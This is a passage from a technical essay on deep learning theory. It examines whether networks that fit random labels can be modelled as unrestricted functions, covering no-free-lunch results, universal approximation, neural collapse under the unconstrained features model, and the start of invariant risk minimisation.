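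A small linear network illustrates this. Its output on the input 1 is the sum of $m$ products $a_r w_r$, divided by $\sqrt{m}$ or by $m$, and training adjusts both the $a_r$ and the $w_r$. All weights start at $+1$ or $-1$, with equal signs in half of the pairs and opposite signs in the other half, so the output starts at 0. The label is 1. Because there is only one input, the kernel is a single number. The table shows $m = 10{,}000$ pairs trained until they fit the label, with the kernel rescaled to start at 2 for both divisors.

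| Sum divided by | Final size of weights in equal-sign pairs | Final size in opposite-sign pairs | Final kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{m} = 100$ | 1.005 | 0.995 | 2.0001 |
| $m = 10{,}000$ | 1.55 | 0.64 | 2.83 |

Both networks fit the label. Adding more pairs would bring the final kernel even closer to its starting value with $\sqrt{m}$, but with $m$ the bottom row would stay the same even for a million pairs. When the inputs are vectors, the neurons' weight vectors can change direction as well as length, so the network can change which directions in the data it responds to. Researchers call this feature learning, and a fixed kernel cannot do it.

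Dividing by $m$ makes the output an average over neurons. As the number of neurons goes to infinity, one can track their distribution instead of each neuron, much as physicists describe a gas by its density. Several groups developed this mean-field approach in 2018 for networks with one hidden layer. Training becomes a flow of this distribution in which neurons can move as far as fitting the data requires, so an infinitely wide network does not have to be lazy.

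Mean-field theory is more realistic in this respect, but it gives weaker guarantees about fitting. Du and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that Chizat and Bach's analysis needs infinitely many neurons and is only heuristic for ReLU networks. Another 2018 analysis, by Mei and colleagues, follows the population loss, and it was unclear whether its approach could explain why training reaches zero loss on a finite training set. In their paper on deep networks, Du and colleagues add that the mean-field results cover only two-layer networks and may require exponentially many neurons. These criticisms concern the first mean-field results, but a description of how an infinite population of neurons moves still does not by itself guarantee that 512 neurons will fit 50,000 random labels.

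Proofs also show that trained networks of finite size do things that kernels cannot. Allen-Zhu and colleagues report two follow-up results on three-layer networks. In one, gradient descent learns functions computed by smaller three-layer networks with smooth activations, in a regime that the network's tangent kernel does not describe. The other proves that no kernel method can match what three-layer residual networks learn. Both assume that the labels follow a pattern simple enough for a small network to express, so neither covers random labels.

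A network can memorise more efficiently when training changes its features. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports experiments in which freezing the embeddings at random values at least quadrupled the width needed to store random facts. The facts had no pattern to learn, so the trained embeddings helped by storing information about the facts, which features fixed before training cannot do.

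## From fitting any labels to modelling a network as any function

With enough neurons and training steps, gradient descent can give a network any values on its training set. Theorists who model a network as an arbitrary function assume something stronger. They treat the trained network as a solution of

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ contains every bounded measurable function. They work out which functions solve this problem, prove something about those functions, and conclude that the network has the same property. The problem involves no layers, weights or training procedure. It doesn't involve a training set either, because the loss is the population loss. The random-label experiments and the convergence proofs concern the training loss.

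### The best function without restrictions

For squared loss, the solution is the conditional mean $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$, the average label among examples with input $x$. To see why, take any function $f$ and expand its squared error around $m$:

$$(f(x)-y)^2 = (f(x)-m(x))^2 + 2\,(f(x)-m(x))(m(x)-y) + (m(x)-y)^2.$$

Hold $x$ fixed and average over $y$. In the middle term, $f(x)-m(x)$ is then a constant, and $m(x)-y$ averages to zero by the definition of $m$, so the term vanishes. Averaging over $x$ as well gives

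$$\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-y)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-m(x))^2] + \mathbb{E}[(y-m(x))^2].$$

The last term does not depend on $f$. The term before it is never negative, and it is zero only if $f$ equals $m$ on all inputs outside a set of probability zero. If the labels lie in a fixed range, their averages do too, so $m$ belongs to $\mathcal{F}$ and minimises the loss.

Suppose that 70% of the examples with a certain input are labelled 1 and the rest are labelled 0. The best output is 0.7, with a mean squared error of 0.21. An output of 1 has an error of 0.30, and an output of 0.5 has an error of 0.25. These errors exceed the minimum by $0.3^2$ and $0.2^2$, which matches the formula.

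The best unrestricted function depends only on how labels relate to inputs, while the best function in a restricted class also depends on which inputs are common. For example, if the label is $x^2$ and only straight lines are allowed, the best line is $x - 1/6$ when inputs are spread evenly over $[0, 1]$ and $x/2 - 1/24$ when they are spread evenly over $[0, 1/2]$. The best unrestricted function is $x^2$ in both cases. A theorist who can ignore the distribution of inputs, the architecture and the optimiser can often solve in one line of working a problem that would be intractable for an actual network.

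### What a finite sample leaves open

In practice, training can only use the training loss, which does not constrain a function's values away from the training inputs. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over $[0, 1]$, the correct label is always 1, and the training set has ten points. One function in $\mathcal{F}$ equals 1 at those ten points and 0 everywhere else. Its training loss is zero and its population loss is 1. A function that equals 1 at the ten points and −1 elsewhere also has zero training loss, but its population loss is 4. For the constant function 1, both losses are zero. All three functions minimise the training loss over the unrestricted class, and so does every other function that matches the ten labels.

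More data does not help. A function can equal 1 at each of a million training points and 0 elsewhere, and its population loss is still 1, because those points have zero total length on the line.

A further difficulty is that when labels are noisy and no input occurs twice, a minimiser of the training loss differs from the population optimum, however large the training set is. The average label among training examples with input $x_i$ is then just $y_i$, so the derivation above, applied to the training set, gives $f(x_i) = y_i$. For example, if 70% of labels are 1 at every input, the population optimum is 0.7 everywhere, but a minimiser of the training loss outputs 1 on about 70% of the training inputs and 0 on the others.

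A network can't equal the function with ten isolated values, since networks are continuous, but it can imitate it. Three ReLU neurons make a triangular spike of height 1 and width 0.001 around a training point $a$:

$$2000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - a + 0.0005) - 4000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a) + 2000\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-a-0.0005).$$

The spike must climb from 0 to 1 within 0.0005, so its slope is 2,000. Ten such spikes take 30 neurons. If they don't overlap, the network fits all ten labels and has a population loss of about 0.993. The same 30 neurons can also produce the constant function 1 by setting every output weight to zero. Both functions belong to the network's class, so the class alone does not determine which one training returns.

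### No free lunch

*PAC Learning; No Free Lunch* (Sutherland, 2025) proves a classical result about any class of two-way classifiers with a VC dimension of at least $2n$. For any learning algorithm that returns functions from the class, there is a distribution that some function in the class labels perfectly, but on which the algorithm, given $n$ examples, has an error rate above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The unrestricted class has infinite VC dimension, so the result applies to it for every $n$.

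The proof uses $2n$ inputs that the class shatters, all equally likely and each labelled by a coin flip. A training set of $n$ examples misses at least half of the inputs. It gives no information about the labels of the inputs it misses, so the algorithm gets half of those wrong on average, and its expected error is at least $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. Since this is an average over labellings, at least one fixed labelling must give an expected error of 1/4 or more. For that labelling, let $q$ be the probability that the error is at most 1/8. The error never exceeds 1, so the expected error is at most $q/8 + (1-q)$. This bound must be at least 1/4, so $q \le 6/7$.

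When the VC dimension is infinite, the theorem applies to every $n$, so no sample size is large enough for all distributions. The class is therefore not probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable. Hirata (2025), in *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, formalised a textbook version of the theorem. Sutherland points out that the bad distribution depends on $n$ and on the algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that there is a single distribution on which an algorithm fails however large $n$ is.

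An older version of the no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible worlds instead of choosing the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. There are eight kinds of bowl, and someone has tasted six. The other two can be labelled as tasty or not in four ways. Whatever an algorithm predicts, it gets both right in one of the four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in the last. Every algorithm's average error on the untasted bowls is therefore 1/2.

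This average gives all labellings equal weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that doing so amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They reject the popular conclusion that all algorithms are equally good, but accept that every procedure that maps data alone to predictions must have an inductive bias. Many standard methods also take a model, or function class, as input, and one can then justify the method relative to that model. On this view, the unrestricted class is a problem because it is a model with no bias. If an algorithm that searches this class does well, the reason must be how it chooses among the functions that fit the data.

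Real data sets are not typical of all possible labellings. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that real problems disproportionately produce data with short descriptions, and that neural networks are biased towards such data too. They report that architectures designed for images can compress data sets from seemingly unrelated fields. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) points out that a bias towards simple functions gains nothing on average over all targets, but can do much better than chance on targets below the maximum complexity. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) writes performance as the inner product of two vectors, each with one entry for every possible target function, so an algorithm does well to the extent that its biases match the targets that actually occur. Modelling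 a network as an arbitrary function leaves those biases out.

### What universal approximation guarantees

Another common justification for the modelling assumption predates the random-label experiments. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any measurable function as closely as one likes, given enough neurons. Their neurons use a "squashing" function, which never decreases and rises from 0 to 1. With a fixed number of neurons, how close the network can come depends on the target function.

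| Target $g$ | Guarantee for some network $f$ | Errors that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, on a closed and bounded region | Uniform: $\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert < \varepsilon$ at every input | None of size $\varepsilon$ or more |
| Any measurable function | In probability: $\Pr[\lvert f(x)-g(x)\rvert > \varepsilon] < \varepsilon$ | Errors of any size on a set of inputs with probability below $\varepsilon$ |
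| Measurable with finite mean square, inputs in a closed and bounded region | In mean: $\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2] < \varepsilon$ | Large errors on rare inputs |

Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended the result for approximation in mean to any bounded, non-constant activation function, and the result for uniform approximation to any that is also continuous. These results don't cover the ReLU, which is unbounded, but Petersen and Zech prove the uniform version for every continuous activation function that is not a polynomial, which includes all the usual ones. They state a version in mean under similar conditions.

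Only the weaker guarantees apply to discontinuous targets. Hornik gives the example of a function that is 0 between −1 and 0 and 1 between 0 and 1. If a network computes a continuous function $f$, its values just to the left and right of zero are close to $c = f(0)$. The largest error is therefore at least $|c|$ on the left and $|1-c|$ on the right, and these cannot both be below 1/2. Adding neurons cannot bring the largest error below 1/2, but it can make the average error as small as one likes.

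The weaker guarantees also don't ensure that a network fits the training points. For example, if a function on $[0, 1]$ equals 1 at the ten training points and 0 elsewhere, the constant function 0 approximates it perfectly, both in probability and in mean, because the ten points have probability zero. Yet it gets all ten training labels wrong. A separate theorem, which Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989, shows that $n$ hidden neurons can reproduce any values at $n$ points exactly.

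They concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few neurons, or a target that the input does not fully determine. This is correct, but the first two causes cover most of what can go wrong in practice. The theorem is about the combined class of functions that networks of every width can represent, and any single network is limited to a much smaller class. In *Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, Gühring, Raslan and Kutyniok (2020) note that for all common activation functions and many relevant function classes, the required width keeps growing as the required accuracy increases.

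For instance, the graph of a network with one input and a single layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons has at most 1,000 corners. A function that alternates between 0 and 1 at $N$ successive points has to change direction at least $N - 2$ times, so this network can alternate at no more than 1,002 points, while an unrestricted function can alternate at any number of them.

One exception is a network with what Petersen and Zech call a "magic" activation function. This is a single continuous function whose graph follows a different polynomial on each of a series of intervals, covering every polynomial with rational coefficients. For any continuous target on a line, one of these polynomials comes as close as one likes, and a single neuron can reproduce it by shifting its input to the right interval. With $d$ inputs, a network of fixed size, with two hidden layers of width $2d^2 + d$, can approximate any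 continuous target to any accuracy. But no practical algorithm could find the right shifts, and nobody uses such an activation function.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning from random labels to unrestricted functions has four steps:

1. Trained networks fit arbitrary labels.
2. So one can treat their values on the sample as free.
3. So with enough data they approach the best function in the unrestricted class.
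4. So theorems about that function describe them.

**Trained networks fit arbitrary labels.** The evidence for this is strong for image classifiers with many more parameters than examples. Zhang and colleagues observed it directly, and the convergence theorems prove it for much wider networks. The claim does not hold for large language models, which are too small to fit arbitrary labels on all their training tokens.

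**Their values on the sample are free.** If a network can produce any outputs on $n$ distinct inputs, then

$$\min_{w}\, \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(x_i; w), y_i) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \min_{u_i}\, \ell(u_i, y_i).$$

A theorist can replace the weights $w$ with one free output $u_i$ for each example. Some analyses of neural collapse, a pattern in the last layer of trained classifiers, go further and treat each example's features as free.

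The equation is exact, but only if the loss depends solely on the outputs at a fixed list of inputs. Weight decay breaks the equation because some outputs then carry a larger penalty than others. Data augmentation makes it harder to justify because each photograph then represents many altered copies with the same label.

**With enough data, they approach the unrestricted optimum.** Random labels don't support this step, and they provide a counterexample. If the labels are random signs, their conditional mean is 0 at every input, so the best unrestricted function is the constant 0, with a population squared loss of 1. A network $f$ that memorises the signs outputs $\pm 1$ on its training inputs. On new inputs, its squared loss is 1 plus the average of $f(x)^2$. If its outputs there are also near $\pm 1$, its loss is about 2, twice the minimum, even though it satisfies the first two premises.

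Gühring and colleagues divide the distance to the optimum into parts that help to locate the problem. Let $R$ be the population loss, $f^*$ the best unrestricted function, $f_{\mathcal{H}}$ the best network of the chosen size, $f_{\mathcal{H},S}$ a network of that size with the lowest loss on the training set $S$, and $\hat f$ the network that training returns. Then

$$R(\hat f) - R(f^*) = \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R(f_{\mathcal{H},S})}_{\text{imperfect training}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{H},S}) - R(f_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{finite sample}} + \underbrace{R(f_{\mathcal{H}}) - R(f^*)}_{\text{limited network}}.$$

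Universal approximation makes the last part small for a large enough network. If the trained network $\hat f$ fits the labels, it has the lowest possible training loss, so one can take $f_{\mathcal{H},S} = \hat f$ and the first part is zero. The middle part remains, and its size depends on which function training finds among the many that an overparameterised network can represent with zero training loss.

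The phrase "with enough data" also conflicts with the first premise. A network of fixed size can memorise only a limited number of random labels, so it can't fit arbitrary labels once the training set is large enough. The network has to grow with the data to keep that ability.

| Size of the network as $n$ grows | Still fits arbitrary labels? | What the lowest training loss leads to |
|---|---|---|
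| Fixed | No, once $n$ exceeds its capacity | The best network of that size |
| Grows slowly enough | No, for large $n$ | The unrestricted optimum, under suitable conditions |
| Grows fast enough to memorise | Yes | Depends on which fitting function training selects |

The middle row describes an established statistical technique, the method of sieves. Hornik and colleagues mention results by White that give rates at which the number of hidden neurons can grow without causing overfitting. The method rigorously connects networks to the unrestricted optimum, but it does so by keeping the network too small to memorise noise. A theorist who cites random labels is describing the case in the bottom row, where the guarantee does not apply.

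Overparameterised networks can still generalise well, since training on true labels does not produce an arbitrary function that fits them. Bartlett and colleagues trained an AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and found that, during training, the gap between its test and training errors correlated closely with the product of its layers' spectral norms, with both true and random labels. Bartlett and colleagues suggest that stochastic gradient descent selects functions whose complexity matches the difficulty of the task. If that is right, the function a network computes after memorising random labels is a poor guide to the one it computes after fitting true labels.

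Even a search with no preference among weights can have a preference among functions. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study an imaginary learner that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the training data to within a tolerance $\tau$. The weights are bounded, and the network has width $W$ and depth $D$. Suppose that a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ stays within $\tau/2$ of the true function on every possible input. Then with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong by more than $\tau$ is at most of order

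$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a dependence on the numbers of inputs and outputs. The reason is that a small network fits inside a large one in many ways. If the extra neurons barely affect the output, most of their weights can vary, so the simple function occupies a large volume of weight settings. Functions that fit the sample and go wrong elsewhere occupy far less once $n$ is large. Drawing weights at random is therefore very different from drawing a function at random.

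This is probably the best theoretical support for the third step, but it requires the data to have a simple explanation. When all labels are random, no small network fits them and the bound guarantees nothing. Madhow and Wang allow some corrupted labels. Their proof takes a small network that computes the true function and adds a narrow spike at each corrupted point, so the combined network fits the wrong labels and is right almost everywhere else. They don't expect the randomly drawn network to contain such spikes. If a fixed share $\epsilon$ of the labels is corrupt, the error is at most of order $W\epsilon$ for suitable depths and sample sizes. For a network 512 neurons wide, this bound is informative only if fewer than about one label in 512 is wrong, even ignoring logarithmic factors.

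How much data is enough depends heavily on such assumptions. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, calculate that about 100 evenly spaced points cover a line of length 1 with gaps of at most 0.01, but a grid with the same spacing in a five-dimensional cube needs $10^{10}$ points. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, and a cube of that dimension would need $10^{6144}$. Real photographs fill only a tiny part of that cube, but the unrestricted class of functions does not reflect this.

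Assuming that the target is smooth reduces the number of examples needed, but often not by enough. For a function of $p$ inputs with smoothness $\beta$, Madhow and Wang bound the average error of their random learner at order $n^{-\beta/(\beta+2p)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. With five inputs and $\beta = 1$, which roughly means that the function has bounded slopes, the exponent is $-1/11$, so halving the bound takes 2,048 times as many examples.

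To apply a theorem about the optimum to a network whose population loss is close to the lowest possible, we still have to show that the network has the property the theorem proves. How much this requires depends on the form of the theorem.

### Three kinds of theorem

Some theorems hold for every bounded measurable function. They apply to a ReLU network with any weights on a closed and bounded set of inputs, because the network is continuous and therefore bounded and measurable there. Applying them requires no evidence about training, so random-label experiments are irrelevant. For example, the decomposition of the squared loss shows that no function has a population loss below $\mathbb{E}[(y - m(x))^2]$. If 70% of labels are 1 at every input and the rest are 0, no network of any size, trained in any way, can have a population loss below 0.21.

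Other theorems state that some function with a certain property exists. To transfer one of these to networks, a theorist has to show that a network can come close to the function and that the property survives the approximation. Low population loss survives because, by the same decomposition, a network whose mean squared distance from $m$ is 0.01 has a loss exactly 0.01 above the minimum. Perfect separation may be lost. For example, some measurable function equals 0 at every negative input and 1 at every positive one, but any network, being continuous, has errors close to 1/2 or larger at some inputs near zero. Even when a suitable network exists, the theorem gives no reason to expect that training finds it.

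Theorems about the minimiser are the most useful, but applying them to a trained network requires the most assumptions. Training must reach a low training loss, the low loss must carry over to new data, and all functions with nearly the lowest population loss must have the property that the theorem proves for the minimiser. The last condition is easy to overlook because the theorem describes exact minimisers, and a trained network is at best close to one.

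For squared loss, near-minimisers resemble each other on most inputs. If a network's population loss exceeds the minimum by $\eta$, its mean squared distance from $m$ is $\eta$, so it differs from $m$ by more than $t$ on at most a fraction $\eta/t^2$ of inputs. With $\eta = 0.01$, at most 4% of its outputs differ from $m$ by more than 0.5. But the bound does not limit the network's slopes, or its errors on inputs that are rare under $\mathcal{D}$. Adding ten triangular spikes of height 1 and width 0.001 to a constant function on $[0,1]$ raises its loss by only about 0.003 but gives it slopes of 2,000.

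With zero-one loss, however, a classifier can come close to the minimum loss and still disagree with the best classifier on every input. Suppose the label at every input is 1 with probability 0.501 and 0 otherwise. The best classifier always answers 1 and is wrong 49.9% of the time, while a classifier that always answers 0 is wrong 50.1% of the time, so their losses differ by only 0.002.

The conditional mean is calibrated, as people would like networks to be. Among the inputs where $m(x) = 0.7$, exactly 70% of labels are 1, so one can read $m(x)$ as a probability. A network that has memorised noisy labels is not calibrated on its training inputs, where it outputs 1 or 0. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the lowest population loss, because the network has reached the lowest training loss. Confusing the two losses can give absurd predictions, such as that a diffusion model,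 which generates images by gradually removing noise, will only ever reproduce its training images. It would do so if it computed the unrestricted minimiser of its training loss.

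## Neural collapse and invariant prediction: two theories built on unrestricted functions

Theorists explain neural collapse, a pattern in the last layer of trained classifiers, by assuming that the network's features can take any values on the training examples. This assumption goes only a little further than what the random-label experiments found. Some of the theory of invariant risk minimisation, a method meant to train models that work on data unlike the training data, also assumes unrestricted functions, but that assumption has to hold on inputs that training never covered.

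### The geometry of the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is usually linear. If $h(x)$ is the vector of outputs from the layer before it, called the features of $x$, the scores are $Wh(x) + b$, where the matrix $W$ has one row for each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that four things tend to happen together when training continues after the network has fitted every label:

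- The features of all training examples in a class converge to a single vector, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their overall average, become equally long and point as far away from each other as possible.
- Each row of $W$ lines up with the mean of its class.
- The network picks the class whose mean is closest to the features.

They called this neural collapse and observed it in several architectures trained on standard image datasets with classes of equal size. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centred means approaches $-1/(K-1)$. In the limit, two means point in opposite directions, three are 120 degrees apart, and four point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With ten classes, the angle is about 96 degrees.

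### Features as free variables

Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020) studied the pattern in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* by removing every layer except the last. In their unconstrained features model, the feature vector $h_i$ of each training example is a free variable that training adjusts directly, along with $W$ and $b$. They describe this as taking overparameterisation to an extreme. The model has features only for the training examples, so it has "no hope of generalizing to a test set".

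In a collapsed solution for three classes with one example each, the features can be three vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart and each of length $\sqrt{2/3}$. Each class's row of $W$ is the same vector as its example's feature, and every entry of $b$ is 1/3. The inner product of a vector with itself is 2/3 and with either of the others $-1/3$. Each example therefore gets a score of $2/3 + 1/3 = 1$ for its own class and $-1/3 + 1/3 = 0$ for the other two, so the squared loss is zero.

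But the loss can be zero without collapse. If every feature vector has a third coordinate that $W$ multiplies by zero, examples in the same class can differ in that coordinate without changing any score. Mixon and colleagues explain the collapse by the dynamics of gradient descent. When $W$ and the features start near zero, the part of them that already has the collapsed form grows exponentially at first, while the rest stays small. In simulations with three classes, three examples per class and 15-dimensional features, smaller starting values led to end points closer to full collapse.

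Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, added penalties, which remove this freedom. Their objective for $n$ training examples is

$$\min_{W,\,b,\,h_1,\dots,h_n}\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(Wh_i+b,\,y_i) + \frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_H}{2}\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2.$$

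Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which turns the scores into probabilities and takes minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct label. They justify the free features by arguing that modern networks have enough parameters to approximate any continuous function, and that collapse concerns only the last layer's features.

They prove that if the classes are equally large and the features have at least $K$ dimensions, every global minimum is collapsed. If the features have more than $K$ dimensions, there are no other local minima. At every other point where the gradient is zero, the loss curves downwards in some direction, so gradient descent from a random start almost surely doesn't converge to that point.

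It takes only a few lines to see why the features within a class merge. Hold $W$ and $b$ fixed. What remains is a sum with a separate term for each example,

$$\frac1n\,\ell(Wh_i+b,\,y_i)+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert h_i\rVert^2.$$

This term is strictly convex in $h_i$ and has a single lowest point. Two examples with the same label have the same term and therefore the same best features. The equal angles come from symmetry. The penalties on $W$ and the features combine into a convex penalty on the matrix of scores, and renaming the classes doesn't change the problem. Averaging a best solution over all renamings therefore cannot make it worse, so some best solution treats all pairs of classes alike.

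This argument doesn't use the inputs $x_i$. It assumes that one example's features can be adjusted without affecting any other's, just as the derivation of the conditional mean assumed that a function's value can be chosen separately at each input. In a real network all examples share the same weights, so whether the model describes real networks is an empirical question.

### Random labels as a test of the model

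If the inputs don't matter, collapse should occur even when the labels have nothing to do with the images. Zhu and colleagues tested this by randomising every label in CIFAR-10. They trained four-layer perceptrons and versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer residual network, at a range of widths. The perceptrons used stochastic gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. In both architectures, wider networks had lower training error and collapsed more completely, and the widest ones fitted all the labels. Images with the same random label, such as a frog and a truck, thus ended up with almost the same features.

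This result supports the model more directly than the original random-label experiments, which showed that a network can produce any outputs on its training set. Here, the networks also arranged their features as the model with free features predicts. The approximation failed for narrower networks, which fitted the labels less well and collapsed less.

A second test compared the model's penalty on large features with ordinary weight decay, which penalises the weights that produce them. Zhu and colleagues argue that the difference is small because, for bounded inputs, small weights in every layer imply small features. They trained ResNet18 on true labels with each type of penalty, and both networks showed neural collapse. Test accuracy was 99.57% with the feature penalty and 99.60% with weight decay on MNIST, and 77.92% and 78.42% respectively on CIFAR-10. Despite these similar results, the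 two penalties aren't equivalent. In the model, the penalty for a given feature vector is the same for every example, but in a network it depends on how large the weights must be to compute that vector from the image.

If the last layer always ends up in the same arrangement, as the theory predicts, it doesn't need to be trained. Zhu and colleagues fixed its weights in that arrangement from the start and reached the same accuracy. In separate runs, they reduced the number of feature dimensions to the number of classes, which removed about 21% of ResNet18's parameters without reducing accuracy.

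### What the model leaves out

Collapse on the training set does not determine what a network does with new images. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet18 with three different optimisers and found that all three runs collapsed but reached noticeably different test accuracies. They point out that infinitely many networks can have the same collapsed training features and generalise differently. Random labels give an extreme case. *Memorization in image classification* reports that networks that memorise the same random labels agree on the training images but differ on unseen inputs.

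Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, criticise the assumption of "infinite expressivity" for this reason. They trained networks with nine hidden layers of 2,048 neurons on pairs of classes from four image collections, after corrupting between 2.5% and 40% of the labels. They measured how far the features of the corrupted training images had moved from the average features of test images of the same true class. The greater this distance, the more spread out the features of the test images were. For cross-entropy, the relationship was roughly linear unless memorisation was too strong. Separating similar images with different labels evidently also disturbs the features of other images like them. This effect cannot occur with free features, because moving one leaves the others unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues therefore assume the link between memorisation and spread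 in their model.

The model also does not describe the earlier layers. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on random labels with data augmentation memorise them only in the last layers, while the earlier layers learn features useful for real classification. The paper's explanation is that augmentation produces more distinct images than the network can memorise one by one, so the network has to use what the altered copies of an image have in common. If so, the useful features appear because the network cannot produce arbitrary values.

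### Deeper models and networks trained end to end

One way to make the model more realistic is to keep several of the final layers and treat only the features that enter them as free variables. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, proved that full collapse across these layers is then generally no longer optimal. They constructed a solution with a lower loss than the collapsed one for four or more layers and at least six classes, and for three layers and at least ten classes.

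This is because weight decay on many layers favours features that span few dimensions. For a chain of $L$ linear layers, penalising the squared weights amounts to penalising the sum of $s^{2/L}$ over the singular values $s$ of their product. For large $L$, this sum is close to the number of non-zero singular values. In this model, which has no constants $b$, the collapsed means of ten classes span ten dimensions. The better solution assigns each class a different one of the ten pairs that five objects can form. In the middle layers, each class mean has non-zero entries only for the two members of its pair, so all ten means fit into five dimensions. The last ReLU restores the ten dimensions needed to tell the classes apart.

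Features within a class still merge in the last layer at every optimum. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, strong weight decay, large step sizes and narrow layers led to solutions with few dimensions. With the opposite settings, training often found full collapse even when collapse was not optimal. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that the optimisation procedure, not global optimality, causes deep collapse when it appears. Garrod and Keating (2024) extended the negative result from squared loss to cross-entropy in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*. They argue that training often reaches collapse because collapsed solutions are more common in the loss landscape than other points where training could stop.

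This means that knowing the best solution would not tell us which one training finds, even if the last few layers could receive any features. The simpler model had made that inference look safe.

Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) object that the unconstrained features model ignores the data. Their paper, *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse*, gives the first proof of collapse for a deep network trained end to end. The network ends with at least two linear layers. Fitting the labels forces all examples in a class to have the same output, so their features can differ only in directions that the last layer maps to zero, like the third coordinate in the example above. Weight decay keeps neighbouring linear layers balanced, so the second-to-last layer produces almost nothing in those directions, and the features within a class must nearly coincide.

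The proof covers gradient descent on the squared loss, but only under demanding conditions. The first layer must have at least as many neurons as there are training examples, which would be 50,000 for CIFAR-10, and from the second layer on, the layers may not get wider. The activation must be smooth, and the starting weights must satisfy a special condition. To show that the class means also become evenly arranged, Jacot and colleagues need either a nearly optimal solution or one that stays stable at large step sizes.

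Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, take the training data into account and prove that the global optima of these more modern networks are approximately collapsed, and that they get closer to full collapse as depth increases. In their experiments on images and text, collapse was also more pronounced in deeper networks.

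Neural collapse also depends on the optimiser. Zhu and colleagues had concluded that it does not, after testing stochastic gradient descent, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight separately, and a third method. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, trained about 3,900 networks and included AdamW, which differs from Adam only in how it applies weight decay. Adam adds the decay term to the gradient before adapting the step, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights separately. The table shows how four measures of collapse changed over training for a nine-layer residual network on the clothing images of FashionMNIST. All four would fall to zero under perfect collapse.

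| Measure | SGD | Adam | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of features within classes | −99.3% | −99.5% | −97.2% |
| Deviation from equal spacing | −63.0% | −63.9% | −32.4% |
| Mismatch between class means and $W$ | −75.1% | −79.5% | −45.2% |
| Size of the sum of $W$'s rows | below −99.5% | −80.6% | rose by far more than 100% |

Under AdamW the features within each class still drew together, but the regular arrangement did not develop fully. The last measure is the most informative. Centred class means add up to zero, so if the rows of $W$ line up with them, the rows must add up to zero too. A gradient step on the cross-entropy loss leaves the sum of the rows unchanged, because the predicted probabilities add up to 1. Under stochastic gradient descent, weight decay therefore shrinks the sum to zero. Adaptive methods rescale each weight's step, so the steps no longer cancel. Zhao and colleagues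 prove that in a simplified version of AdamW the sum does not go to zero.

The theorem of Zhu and colleagues describes the minima of a penalised loss. AdamW does not descend that loss, because it applies its weight decay outside the gradient, so this result does not refute the theorem. But the theorem also doesn't describe networks trained with AdamW, however many parameters they have. Zhao and colleagues also report two runs that differed only in their momentum setting and reached almost the same final training loss, but showed clearly different degrees of collapse. So we can't infer the geometry of a network's features just from knowing that it can fit anything and has fitted its training set.

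### One predictor for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation addresses a different problem, which is that networks often rely on patterns that hold in the training data but not elsewhere. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) mentions a network that learned to recognise cows by the green pastures behind them and failed on cows at the beach. To avoid this, Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019 to use data from several environments, such as different places or cameras, and to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them.

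The method looks for a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a predictor $w$ that works on those features. Let $R_e$ be the population loss in environment $e$ and $\mathcal{H}_w$ the class of allowed predictors. The problem is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad R_e(w\circ\Phi)=\min_{v\in\mathcal{H}_w} R_e(v\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

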